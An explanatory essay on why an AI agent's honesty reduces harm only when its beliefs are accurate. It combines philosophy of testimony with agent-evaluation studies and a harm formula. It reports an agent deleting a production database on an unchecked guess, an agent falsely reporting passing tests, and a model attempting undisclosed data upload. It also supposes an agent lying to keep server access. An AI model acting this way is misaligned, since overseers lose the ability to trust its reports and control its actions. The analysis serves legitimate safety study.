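# Why an AI agent's honesty limits harm only when its beliefs about the world are accurate

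## What do honesty, truthfulness and accuracy mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Today it is usually a large language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The longer the task, the less of it the people in charge can retrace, and the more they rely on the agent's reports. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* that a person may have full authority to stop such a system and still lack the information needed to use that authority. Some safety research therefore aims to produce agents that do not lie. But an agent that never lies can still be wrong, and a person who acts on its mistaken report can cause harm.

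Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of moving its customer records to a new server. The agent copies the data, reads the copying program's last message, "finished", and writes to the engineer on duty, "The backup is complete. It is safe to delete the old database." The agent believes this, and the engineer deletes the database. But the copying program skips any table that another process is using and prints "finished" regardless, so the deletion destroys three months of orders that were never copied.

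In 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wiped the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, according to the founder's account in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. The agent had run into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and the company later recovered the data. When the founder asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a copy that developers use for testing, and that it had not checked. This explanation came after the fact, so it is weak evidence of what the agent believed when it acted.

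Because the example is made up, we can stipulate that the agent believes the backup is complete. That belief is part of the agent's *world model*, its internal picture of its situation and of what its actions will cause. The model also includes the mistaken assumption that a program that prints "finished" has copied everything. *Honesty* is a match between what the agent says and what it believes, which philosophers also call sincerity. *Truthfulness* is a match between what the agent says and the facts, whatever it believes. *Accuracy* is a match between what it believes and the facts. The agent in the example honestly reported an inaccurate belief, so its report was false.

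Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the distinction a mathematical form. They describe the environment by two causal models, one that records how things really are and one that records how the agent takes them to be. Let Y be the matter in question (is the backup complete?) and let o be everything the agent has observed. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if no other answer is more probable by the agent's own model:

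P_agent(Y = y | o) ≥ P_agent(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible answer ŷ.

Whether an agent is honest does not depend on the true state of Y, so Friedl and colleagues can say that even an agent that knows very little can always be honest. Truthfulness, they say, may be too demanding a requirement.

Their condition concerns only the agent's best guess. An agent that is 55% sure and an agent that is 99% sure could both honestly answer "complete", but an engineer about to delete something would want to know how sure the agent is. To provide that information, the agent has to state probabilities, and they have to be good ones. An agent is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that nine in ten of the claims to which it gives 90% are true. Calibration is a property of an agent's track record and can't be judged from a single report. It also falls well short of accuracy,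 since a calibrated agent is still wrong about one in ten of its 90% claims.

A false report that states what the agent believes is an *honest mistake*. Friedl and colleagues use the example of a football referee to show how such mistakes arise. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats their error on a day when they are wrong. Nobody in his position could have done better, because the information was missing. Another referee has linesmen who never err, but he thinks somebody has bribed them and overrules a correct call. He had all the information he needed and a bad model of the world. The agent with the database had some of both problems. It could not tell from the word "finished" whether the copy was complete, and it did not know that it could not tell. With a better world model, it still would not have known which tables were missing, but it would have had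 a reason to check.

Xiao and colleagues describe another way to make an honest mistake, one specific to AI agents. The software around the model, which they call the harness, controls what stays in the model's memory. If the harness drops a failed result or leaves it out of a summary before the model writes its final report, the model may form a mistaken judgment and report it faithfully.

The field does not use these words consistently. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) separated truthfulness from honesty and noted that characterising an AI system's honesty first requires characterising its beliefs. But *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces a text on Claude's intended character in which "truthful" means that Claude sincerely asserts only what it believes to be true, which this report calls honesty. The same text also forbids Claude to mislead through selective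 emphasis or technically true statements, so its notion of honesty covers more than whether Claude's statements match its beliefs.

### The four combinations

Honesty and accuracy can vary separately, which gives four cases. In all four, the facts of the example are that tables are missing and the backup is incomplete.

| The agent believes the backup is | It reports | Honest? | Report true? | The engineer |
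|---|---|---|---|---|
| incomplete | "incomplete" | yes | yes | keeps the old database |
| incomplete | "complete" | no | no | deletes it |
| complete | "complete" | yes | no | deletes it |
| complete | "incomplete" | no | yes | keeps the old database |

The engineer reads the same sentence whether the agent lied or made an honest mistake, and the company loses the same orders. But the two problems need different fixes. Training the agent not to lie, or catching it when it does, would help with the lie but not with the honest mistake, because in that case the agent wasn't lying.

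In the last row, the agent thinks the backup is complete but says that it is not, perhaps because it would lose its access to the old server if the engineer switched that server off. The statement happens to be true, but it is still a lie on the usual definition, which depends on the speaker's belief and intent. Xiao and colleagues likewise allow for a factually correct claim that conflicts with the system's own judgment. The false belief and the lie cancel out because the question has only two possible answers. If the engineer had asked how many tables were on the new server, a lie based on a false belief would almost certainly have been false as well.

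If the agent in the last row became honest but kept the same beliefs, it would move up a row. It would then report "complete", and the engineer would delete the database. Nobody should rely on a dishonest agent happening to be misinformed, but the example shows that making an agent more honest does not guarantee that it will do less harm.

### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

To tell a lie from an honest mistake, a researcher needs evidence of what the speaker believes that is independent of the statement itself. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test around this requirement. They argue that many supposed tests of honesty only check whether a model answers correctly, which makes a better-informed model look more honest than it is.

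MASK has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a question with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps.

1. The researchers put the model under pressure to say something false, for instance through a role or a task that a false statement would serve. They do not simply order it to lie. What the model then says about the proposition is its statement, S. In a separate exchange they ask about the same proposition neutrally, three times over, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, B.
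2. A second language model reads all the replies and translates each one into a value of the proposition, such as "above 5%". Vague replies get no value.
3. A program compares S with B, which gives honesty, and B with the true answer T, which gives accuracy.

An example counts as a lie when S ≠ B. The two scores are then

honesty = 1 − P(Lie), where P(Lie) is the share of examples in which S ≠ B;

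accuracy = the share of examples in which B = T.

The honesty score does not use T, and the accuracy score does not use S. To apply the method to the database, an evaluator would ask the agent which tables are on the new server, first with nothing at stake and then when a manager is pressing to have the old server switched off tonight. If the answer changes, the agent is lying. If it says "all of them" both times, it is honest, but somebody still has to check the server to find out whether it is right.

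Ren and colleagues compared the automated scoring with their own hand labels on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they also removed the pressure and asked it whether its answer had been true. Its verdicts matched theirs in 83.6% of cases.

A model can get a high honesty score without often giving explicitly honest answers, because evasive replies and cases without a stable belief do not count as lies. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of examples, which gives it an honesty score of 86.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6%, for a score of 73.4%. But Llama gave an explicitly honest answer in only 13.9% of examples, against 47.6% for Claude, and its accuracy was 23.0%, against 82.2%. Llama seldom lied largely because it seldom said anything definite that contradicted a definite belief. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and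 the figures are included to show how the measure behaves. Across the models tested, larger ones were more accurate but not more honest.

MASK also mostly covers public, settled facts, and this limit matters more for agents. When a prompt supplies the relevant facts, the test skips the neutral questions and treats the model as having absorbed those facts. Its accuracy score therefore tells us little about whether an agent has correctly read its own situation, and the database failure came from a mistaken belief of that kind.

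Xiao and colleagues propose looking for an agent's belief in its original reasoning text, the intermediate steps the model writes before it answers. In their example, an agent runs a set of software tests and one fails. The agent notes the failure in its reasoning but reports that all tests passed. The execution log proves the report false, but only the reasoning text gives evidence that the agent believed otherwise when it wrote the report. The method assumes that the reasoning text reflects the model's judgment, which is not always true. Xiao and colleagues cite a case in which a model tried to upload data to an outside address although its reasoning described a reply without any use of tools. Questioning the agent afterwards is not a safe substitute for the reasoning text, because the agent may have changed its mind by then.

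### Does a language model believe anything?

All of this assumes that an AI agent has beliefs. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that the simplest systems do not. A bare language model generates statistically likely continuations of a text, and a plain question-answering program built on one does not, properly speaking, have beliefs. A simple reply is that a model that reliably names Paris as the capital of France seems to know it, and whoever knows something presumably believes it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out that argument and objects that a system can carry information about the world without believing anything, and that even in minds that do have beliefs, not every internal representation is one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, take a middle position. They treat it as a live hypothesis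 that models keep track of what is true, because doing so is so useful for predicting text. If models' internal representations turn out not to meet the conditions for belief, however, then talk of belief is probably not very useful.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do, without trying to settle what a belief is. They gave models cases with an unknown yes-or-no answer: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment will score higher. For each case they asked 16 differently worded questions, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. If a model has something like a belief, a single number inferred from some of its answers should predict the others. For highly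 capable models it did, and the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability provided over 90% of that predictive power. Weak models' answers were much less coherent.

Smolin and Wilder admit that a sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that they amount to belief. They also tested only one-off decisions, not agents working for hours. Differences between runs make it harder to establish what an agent believed at a given moment. In the two models they examined for this, about half of the variation in the stated probability for a given case came from the line of reasoning the particular run happened to take, so another run of the same model may honestly give a different answer to the same question.

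We can ask what honesty is worth without settling any of this, using a working definition of belief close to the one Ren and colleagues use. An agent believes what it consistently states and acts on when it has no incentive to do otherwise. The agent with the database believes that the backup is complete if it says so to anyone who asks and also plans its next steps as though the orders were on the new server. If an agent's answers and actions aren't consistent in this way, it has no belief on the matter, and its report is neither honest nor dishonest.

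### The argument in three steps

1. An honest agent reports what it believes. Honesty does not require it to be right, or to look again.
2. An honest report that an action is safe can therefore be no more reliable than the belief behind it. If one in twenty of the actions that an agent believes safe is in fact harmful, then one in twenty of its honest assurances is false, and making the agent still more honest will not change that figure.
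3. Agents do hold false beliefs about what their actions will cause, and some of those actions are harmful. (This is a claim about actual agents, and it could turn out to be false of very capable ones.) In such cases an honest agent gives no warning, so its honesty limits harm only where its beliefs about the world are accurate.

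## Why does trustworthy testimony need competence as well as sincerity?

The engineer with the old database has not looked at the new server, so she has to infer that the backup is complete from the agent's report that it is. Philosophers call such a report *testimony*, meaning a statement that a speaker offers others as a reason to believe its content. Most of what anybody knows about history, medicine or the whereabouts of their friends comes from testimony, and there is a large literature on when a hearer may conclude that something is true because a speaker said it.

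### Two conditions on a trustworthy speaker

Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, looks for the weakest property of a speaker that would make this step safe. One candidate is the plain conditional "if the agent reports that the backup is complete, then it is complete". Logicians count this conditional as false only when the agent makes the report and the backup is incomplete, so it is true whenever the backup is complete, whatever the agent is like. An engineer who had already inspected the new server and found the backup complete would know that the conditional was true, but she would have learned nothing about the agent, and its report would give her no further reason to believe anything.

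Fricker therefore wants a property that depends on what the speaker is like. She ends up with two conditions. A speaker S is trustworthy with respect to an utterance in which she asserts that P if and only if

1. the utterance is sincere, and
2. S is competent with respect to P on that occasion, which means that if S were sincerely to assert that P, then P would be the case.

Sincerity here is judged one utterance at a time, so even a habitual liar can be sincere on one occasion. Competence depends on the speaker, the topic and the occasion. Somebody who gets a great deal wrong may still be right about what she had for breakfast, and a generally reliable person becomes less reliable when a matter upsets her or her circumstances mislead her. In a later essay, *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker imagines a mechanic whose statements about her car are all true but whose driving directions are wildly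 wrong. The database agent may have written excellent code all week, but that is little evidence that it knows what the copying program skipped.

Fricker deliberately defined the competence condition by what S would sincerely *assert* rather than what S believes. A speaker may hold some beliefs too weakly to assert them, and if her false beliefs are among these, they don't harm her hearers. An agent could have a fair number of false beliefs and still be competent in this sense, provided that it wouldn't assert them.

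If a speaker is sincere and competent about P and asserts that P, then P is true. Honest mistakes come from a lack of competence, and lies from a lack of sincerity. Fricker doesn't count a misinformed liar who happens to say something true as trustworthy, which seems right, because a hearer who relied on such a speaker would be relying on luck. Waterman and Tebben (2016) also hold that judging someone trustworthy typically means judging them both competent and sincere.

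### Why people need both

Williams (2002), in *Truth and Truthfulness*, arrives at a similar pair by imagining a small society that has a language but little else. A member who is up a tree, or who was at the river this morning, can tell the others something they are not placed to see for themselves, which Williams calls a purely positional advantage. Everyone gains from pooling what they know, but only if the contributors have two dispositions. Williams calls the first Accuracy, which is taking the trouble to acquire correct beliefs and pass them on in a reliable form, and the second Sincerity, which is saying what one actually believes. Members can't take Sincerity for granted in one another, because a hunter who has found prey, for example, may prefer to keep it for his family.

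Williams capitalizes "Accuracy" and "Sincerity" because he uses the words in a special sense. His Accuracy is a trait of a person or group that makes accurate beliefs more likely.

Williams remarks that the people we rely on had better be "not just sincere but correct". We can define Sincerity by mentioning only what the speaker believes, and it involves truth only indirectly, because beliefs aim at being true. We can't define Accuracy without mentioning truth. If everyone in the little society were perfectly Sincere but nobody were Accurate, the pool would be a faithful collection of their beliefs, mistakes included. With Accuracy but no Sincerity, each of them would know a good deal, but the pool would be useless.

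The two virtues help each other. Williams counts wishful thinking and self-deception among the main obstacles to getting things right, and resisting them takes a kind of honesty with oneself. But he insists that Accuracy also depends on method, which honesty with oneself does not supply. The Romans used to offer grain to chickens before a battle and took it as a good sign if the chickens ate. Williams says that, insofar as this was a way of predicting the result, it was a poor one. An augur might have badly wanted to know the truth, watched the chickens closely and told the admiral exactly what he had concluded, but the admiral would still have learned nothing about how the battle would go. The agent that took "finished" to mean "everything copied" was in much the same position as the augur, although its method was better and would usually have worked.

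Williams also explains why someone in this position may not notice. Difficult inquiries seldom end in certainty, and pursuing it would take too much effort, so people leave some avenues unexplored, often without knowing which ones. They can then easily conclude that they have taken enough care. The agent with the database missed a check in this way, without ever deciding to skip it.

### What counts as evidence for each

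To find out whether she can rely on the agent's message, the engineer would need to ask about both its sincerity and its competence. For sincerity, does the agent gain anything if she believes that the backup is complete? Does it give the same answer to everyone who asks? Has it reported its own failures when it could have hidden them? For competence, could it see the tables on the new server, or only the last line that the copying program printed? Does it know what the program does with a table in use? How often have its reports about similar copies been right? Even if every answer about the agent's sincerity were reassuring, she still wouldn't know whether the orders are on the new server.

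A record of true reports is evidence of both sincerity and competence because, apart from flukes, each report was both sincere and correct. An agent that regularly admits its mistakes gives good evidence that it is sincere, but its admissions are also evidence that it makes mistakes.

Fricker points out that even a way of forming beliefs with a good record can be one that might easily go wrong on the present occasion. Suppose the agent has made forty backups, all on Sunday nights when nothing else was using the database, and all forty were complete. That is some evidence that the agent is competent at making backups on Sunday nights, but much weaker evidence about a backup on a Tuesday afternoon.

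For this reason Fricker thinks that a hearer does better to work out why the speaker is making the statement than to extrapolate from past successes. Her example is a dependable friend who suddenly claims to have seen flying saucers. The friend may be joking, mad, or the victim of an elaborate trick, or the saucers may be real. Establishing that she is sincere rules out the joke but leaves us to choose among the other three explanations.

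The two conditions also differ in how much a hearer may assume. Fricker wants hearers to stay alert throughout a conversation, though they may do this without thinking about it. She is arguing against philosophers who give hearers a right to believe whatever anyone tells them unless they have strong evidence that the speaker is untrustworthy. In her view, an alert hearer may assume that a speaker is sincere unless there are noticeable signs of duplicity. The hearer may assume competence only on matters about which people are nearly always right, such as their own names, where they work, what they had for breakfast and which familiar objects are in front of them. On anything else, the hearer needs to know something specific about the speaker's abilities and circumstances. Fricker treats the two differently because insincerity tends to show in a speaker's manner, while somebody who is sincerely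 wrong may sound exactly like somebody who is right.

Fricker's claim about manner now looks too optimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes psychological evidence that people are not very good at telling when testimony is false, and Fricker later discussed experiments in which subjects did badly at spotting lies from behaviour. She replied that in everyday life hearers also use what they know about the people and situations around them, and that the experiments are not strong evidence against this. That may be so, but her account then relies more on hearers knowing a speaker's motives than on their reading the speaker's manner.

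People's motives give some support to the default assumption that speakers are sincere. An older version of the entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), points out that people only occasionally have a good reason to lie, and that lying is usually more trouble than telling the truth. But nobody needs a motive to make an honest mistake. If the engineer's company removed every reason the agent might have to deceive her, the tables would still be missing.

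### Does the speaker have to believe what she says?

An example from Jennifer Lackey, as told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seems to show that sincerity isn't needed at all. Stella, a creationist, teaches fourth-graders. She has read the textbooks on evolution, but her commitments prevent her from believing them. In a biology lesson she nevertheless tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Lackey argues that the children now know something their teacher does not believe. She used the example against the view that hearers can learn from testimony only what the speaker already knows, but it is an equal problem for Fricker's sincerity condition.

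Philosophers still argue over Lackey's conclusion and over which versions of the view she attacked can survive it. Even if she is right, the children have a true belief because the textbooks are right and Stella follows them. If her textbook were wrong, the children would learn its mistakes in the same way. The example therefore counts against treating sincerity as strictly necessary, but it doesn't remove the need for a reliable source. Fricker could add that she was analysing the normal case, where a statement is true because the speaker believes it and the belief is true, and that Stella's lesson is not such a case.

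Another of Lackey's examples separates a speaker's reliability from her having good reasons for what she believes. Persia's eye doctor warns her that his drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours, but for once he is mistaken. Persia ignores him for no good reason, sees a badger in the car park, and later tells her friend Fred about it. She is sincere, but given the doctor's warning she ought to have doubted her eyes. Fred knows nothing about the drops, and Lackey holds that he can come to know from Persia that there was a badger. Although Persia had bad reasons for trusting her eyes, they were working, and Fred's belief depended on them.

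If the agent had pasted the new server's own list of tables into its message, the engineer could have relied on the list whether or not the agent believed it, as long as the agent had copied it accurately. She would have been relying on the server, as Stella's pupils rely on the textbook.

### Does giving one's word make a statement true?

Some philosophers think the discussion so far has left out the relationship between the speaker and the hearer. On the *assurance view*, defended by Richard Moran among others, a friend who tells you that the ice cream shop is open does more than produce a sign that it is open. She invites you to trust her and gives you her word. Defenders of the view argue that an assurance has to be intentional, whereas your fingerprint in the shop is evidence that you were there whether or not you meant to leave it. They conclude that an assurance can justify a belief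 in some way that evidence doesn't.

If "justify" has anything to do with being right, it is hard to see how a friend's giving you her word could justify your belief. Lackey imagines an eavesdropper, Evelyn, who overhears your friend. Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do and is as good a judge of what people tell her. Your friend gave her word only to you, but your belief that the shop is open seems no better supported than Evelyn's. Or suppose that a colleague reads, over the engineer's shoulder, the message that the agent addressed only to the engineer. If the backup is incomplete, the same orders are lost whichever of them acts on the message.

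You have a right to complain that Evelyn lacks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Katherine Hawley's view that when you trust people, rather than merely rely on them, you assume they have made a commitment. It is fitting to feel betrayed if somebody breaks a commitment to you, whereas if a shelf collapses under your vase, you may be disappointed but it would be odd to feel betrayed.

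Suppose an honest speaker mistakenly tells you that a shop is open. The shop is closed whatever she committed herself to, but her commitment determines whether you can complain. If she committed only to saying what she believes, she has kept her commitment and you have no complaint. If she vouched for the truth of her statement, she has let you down, though not in bad faith, and probably owes you an apology.

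The assurance theorist can reply that a speaker who will have to answer for a mistake has a reason to check first, and the older Stanford entry lists reputation and sanctions among the things that keep testimony reliable. Accountability does help make testimony true, but it does so by getting the speaker to check, so Evelyn benefits as well. It also works only if the speaker minds being blamed and is able to check, and an agent that can't see the new server learns nothing about it by making a promise.

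### Is the gap only a matter of definition?

One objection is that this argument defines honesty too narrowly. We would not call an accountant honest if she wrote down whatever figure came into her head, even if she sincerely believed it. We expect her to look things up and to say how sure she is. If honesty includes this care and calibration, an honest agent would have counted the tables, and the supposed gap between honesty and accuracy would come only from the narrow definition.

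Williams offers this objection some support. He notes that "truthfulness" can cover both of his virtues, and he thinks the authority of academics rests on both, since they must take care as well as avoid lying. He also thinks Sincerity requires more than avoiding lies. For example, a woman who has been reading your letters might tell you, "Someone has been opening your mail." Her statement is true and she believes it, but you may well not trust her again, and Williams thinks that would be reasonable.

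But extending honesty to rule out misleading omissions makes the speaker share more of its beliefs without making them more accurate. An agent that told the engineer everything it believed about the backup would still have said the backup was complete, because it mistakenly believed that it was.

Adding care is a more serious proposal. Careful inquirers have more accurate beliefs on the whole, and an agent that had compared the two servers would have saved the orders. But careful people can still be wrong. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Truth and Truthfulness* gives an example, though it is aimed at a different part of Williams's argument. A member of the little society keeps shouting that a bear is coming. Each time, it is an enemy in a very good bear suit, and everything that happens afterwards fits the bear theory. He is sincere and as careful as anyone could reasonably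 ask, but he is wrong every time. His mistake is harmless as long as bears and enemies call for the same response, but it may do his neighbours great harm once they don't.

Sincerity and calibration together are still not enough to make testimony trustworthy. A calibrated agent still makes honest mistakes, and it can be calibrated over its whole record while being overconfident about databases and underconfident about everything else.

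The objector could go further and define honesty to include success in forming true beliefs. Williams comes close to this with Accuracy, which requires methods that lead to true beliefs. Under such a definition, honest agents would be reliable by and large. But showing that an agent doesn't lie would no longer be enough to show that it is honest. We would also have to show that its methods work in its situation, so the question about competence would remain. The wider ideal may well be the better one to train for, but it is a bad idea to test for the narrower one and then claim that an agent meets the wider one.

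### When the speaker is an AI agent

We might doubt whether an AI agent gives testimony at all. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that we can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Her test is whether the thing has a will, and she applies it broadly enough to include firms and government bodies. Fricker similarly excludes what she calls the barometer approach, where someone learns about the world from correlations between the sounds some creatures make and how things are, without regarding the creatures as agents who mean anything.

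The argument about accuracy changes little if an AI agent is more like a barometer than a speaker. The engineer needs a speaker to be both sincere and competent. Sincerity doesn't apply to a barometer, but she still needs its readings to match the facts.

Fricker's defaults about what a hearer may assume rest on common knowledge about people, which is that those who seem sincere nearly always are, and that they are nearly always right about everyday things. She says explicitly that the defaults hold only insofar as these are facts. They are facts about human beings, and somebody would have to establish the corresponding facts about an AI agent separately. There is already some reason to doubt that the safe topics would be the same. A shop assistant hardly ever mistakes the shop for a training room, but the PocketOS agent, by its own later account, made roughly that kind of mistake.

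The usual grounds for presuming sincerity are also about people. The older Stanford entry mentions moral upbringing, the fear of losing a reputation and the bond that forms even between strangers in conversation. An AI agent's training might provide similar grounds, but that needs separate evidence, and text has no tone of voice to judge by. Neutral questioning and the agent's reasoning text can partly make up for this, but they are mainly evidence of sincerity rather than competence.

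Fricker prefers to judge a speaker's competence by understanding the speaker, not just by a record of past successes. We can usually do this with people, because we have lived among them and know roughly when they go wrong. Few engineers understand an AI agent that well, which also makes its competence harder to judge. They have to rely on the record, and since separate runs of one model can honestly disagree, as Smolin and Wilder found, that record covers many runs rather than one consistent informant. An engineer in this position would learn more by asking the agent what it had looked at than by asking whether it was telling the truth. If the agent had answered that it had read the word "finished", she would have had a reason to open the new server and count the tables.

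## How much harm does an honest report prevent when some of the agent's beliefs are wrong?

If the agent had known about the missing tables and said so, the engineer would have kept the old database and the company would have lost nothing. Honesty usually prevents harm this way, with the agent recognising a danger and reporting it so that somebody can stop the action. Xiao and colleagues say that supervisors use an agent's reports to decide whether to accept a result, investigate a failure or step in. An engineer who reads "complete" has no reason to do anything except accept the result. A simple calculation shows how much preventing harm depends on the agent recognising the danger.

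### A formula for the harm that remains

Suppose an agent proposes N actions, of which a share r are harmful, and tells its supervisor whether each one is safe. The *detection rate*, c, is the probability that the agent recognises a harmful action as harmful. The *honesty rate*, h, is the probability that it reports a danger it has recognised. The supervisor blocks every action the agent reports as dangerous and allows the rest.

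Of the N r harmful actions, the agent recognises N r c and reports N r h c. The supervisor blocks those, so

harmful actions that go ahead = N r (1 − h c).

Honesty and detection multiply. Raising h by some amount prevents more harm the higher c is, and if c is zero it prevents none. We can also split the remaining harm by its cause:

N r (1 − h c) = N r (1 − c) + N r c (1 − h).

N r (1 − c) is the number of honest mistakes, and N r c (1 − h) is the number of lies. Perfect honesty (h = 1) reduces the number of lies to zero but doesn't change the number of honest mistakes.

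The table works this out for 1,000 proposed actions of which 5%, or 50, are harmful. The numbers are illustrative.

| Detection rate c | Honesty rate h | Honest mistakes | Lies | Harmful actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.75 | about 7 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

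Raising honesty from h = 0.9 to 1 cuts the harmful actions from 14 to 10 for an agent that recognises four in five dangers (c = 0.8), but only from 41 to 40 for an agent that recognises one in five. If the first agent's honesty stays at 0.9 and its detection rises to 0.95 instead, about 7 harmful actions remain, fewer than the 10 that remain with perfect honesty and detection at 0.8.

At c = 0.95, though, lies outnumber honest mistakes by nearly two to one, and honesty becomes the better thing to work on. Lies and honest mistakes do equal harm when c = 1/(2 − h), which is about 0.91 for an agent with h = 0.9. Whether a developer should improve honesty or accuracy therefore depends on the agent's current levels of both, and on how much effort each improvement would take, which the formula leaves out.

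### Where real agents stand

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to the product h c. The researchers collected 263 risky "skills" from public marketplaces. A skill is a package of instructions and code that extends what an agent can do, and these hid dangers such as leaking the user's data. The researchers paired each skill with an innocent task on an isolated test system and counted how often the agent recognised the risk and warned the user. Across 15 combinations of a model and the software around it, the rate ran from about 20% (Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google's Gemini CLI) to about 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code). If these rates carried over to our 50 harmful actions, and a supervisor blocked everything the agent warned about, 40 would go ahead with the worst system and 10 with the best. The models tested were available by the middle of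 2026, and the researchers had picked the cases for being risky.

In all 15 systems, the agent took the dangerous action more than twice as often without any sign of recognising the risk as it did after recognising it. GPT-5.4 did so without any sign in 16.7% of cases and after recognising the risk in 2.7%. These figures suggest that missed dangers account for most of the harm, although the larger one may include some concealment as well as honest mistakes, because an agent that noticed a danger and kept quiet would also have shown no sign.

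An agent's reasoning text can help show whether it missed a danger or hid it. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) took recorded agent runs, cut them off just before a decision that mattered for safety, and had 20 models write the next thought and the next action. A panel of language models then judged whether the thought recognized the risk at all and whether the action was safe. The most common path to an unsafe action was for the model to treat the request as routine in its thought and then carry it out. This weakly supports the view that agents mostly miss dangers rather than hide them. Judging recognition was the least reliable part of the method. Human annotators agreed with one another only 64% of the time, and in a validation test a panel of judges matched the human label in 68% of cases.

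The detection rate also depends on what the agent is doing during the measurement. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents answer abstract questions about the risk in a scenario, judge the risk in a recorded run of it, and then carry out the task themselves. The agents showed strong awareness of risk when asked directly but often lost it while doing the task. A company that estimates c by quizzing its agent will probably overestimate it.

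### When the assumptions fail

The formula treats all harmful actions as equally bad. Suppose instead that 5 of the 50 would each do 100 units of damage and the other 45 would each do one unit. With c = 0.8 and h = 0.9 as before, the agent still misses 10 dangers and lies about 4.

- One agent recognises four of the five big dangers and lies about all four. It misses the fifth and nine of the small ones. The damage is 509 units, and perfect honesty would cut it to 109.
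- The other agent misses all five big dangers and five small ones, and its four lies are about small ones. The damage is again 509 units, but perfect honesty would cut it only to 505.

Both agents let 14 harmful actions through, and perfect honesty would bring both down to 10. The value of honesty differs a hundredfold because the agents lie about different actions. An agent that deceives its supervisors on purpose has most to gain by lying about the actions they would most want to stop, so there is some reason to fear that real agents will follow the lying agent's pattern. If they do, the simple formula badly understates the value of honesty.

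Agents may also miss some kinds of danger more often than others. Liu and colleagues found that agents warned about 70% of the skills that sent data to outsiders, but only 19% of those that took over the agent's own instructions. A hijacked agent may then ignore its other safeguards, so the dangers agents were worst at noticing could be among the most harmful.

The formula also gives an average, and two agents with the same average can behave very differently. If an honest agent with c = 0.8 makes independent mistakes, it lets through about 10 of the 50 harmful actions, give or take a few. If all 50 depend on a single assumption, such as what "finished" means, the agent has an 80% chance of catching them all and a 20% chance of catching none. A supervisor who has seen several good batches might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the agent hardly ever misses anything.

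Honesty about recognised dangers (h) may also fall as detection (c) improves, because the agent might detect more of the dangers it would prefer to hide. If c rose from 0.8 to 0.95 while h fell from 0.9 to 0.76, the supervisor would still face 14 harmful actions.

The supervisor may also stop only a share b of the actions reported as dangerous, in which case N r (1 − b h c) harmful actions go ahead. With c = 0.8 and perfect honesty, a supervisor who stops nine in ten still ends up with 14 harmful actions, and one careless enough to stop none gets no benefit from the agent's honesty. Sometimes the warning comes too late to act on. In 2 to 8% of cases, depending on the system, Liu and colleagues' agents reported a risk but went ahead anyway, or gave the warning only after the damage was done. Sometimes nobody is there to receive the warning. When Shang and colleagues edited some of their scenarios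 so that nobody could review the action before it took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe cases became unsafe. In one scenario, models that had at first held back customers' personal data shared it once the user had approved this in advance and gone offline.

Finally, the model assumes that supervisors allow whatever the agent calls safe, without checking for themselves. In practice they may check, and how much they check may depend on how honest they think the agent is. Suppose an engineer's own inspections catch half of the harmful actions that get past the agent. With c = 0.2 and h = 0.9, her inspections reduce the number of harmful actions that go ahead from 41 to about 20. If her company then makes the agent perfectly honest, and she stops inspecting because it never lies, the number nearly doubles to 40.

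### What the word "safe" is worth to a listener

The same numbers tell the engineer how far a report should change her mind. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of a witness whose reliability the listener doesn't know. With some probability ρ the witness is reliable and reports exactly how things are. Otherwise the witness is a "randomizer", who makes a positive report with a fixed probability a, whatever the facts. Suppose the claim is that an action is safe, and that before hearing anything the listener gives a probability r to its being harmful. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is harmful after the witness has called it safe is

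r a (1 − ρ) / [r a (1 − ρ) + (1 − r)(ρ + a (1 − ρ))].

Our agent is the special case in which ρ = h c and a = 1, since it says "safe" whenever it fails to report a danger. The expression then simplifies to r (1 − h c)/(1 − r h c). With r = 5%, a report of "safe" from a perfectly honest agent lowers the probability of harm to about 1% if c = 0.8. If c = 0.2, the probability falls only to about 4%, so the engineer learns very little even though the agent is completely honest. An agent that recognised every danger but reported only one in five would be exactly as useful to her, because the expression depends only on r and the product h c.

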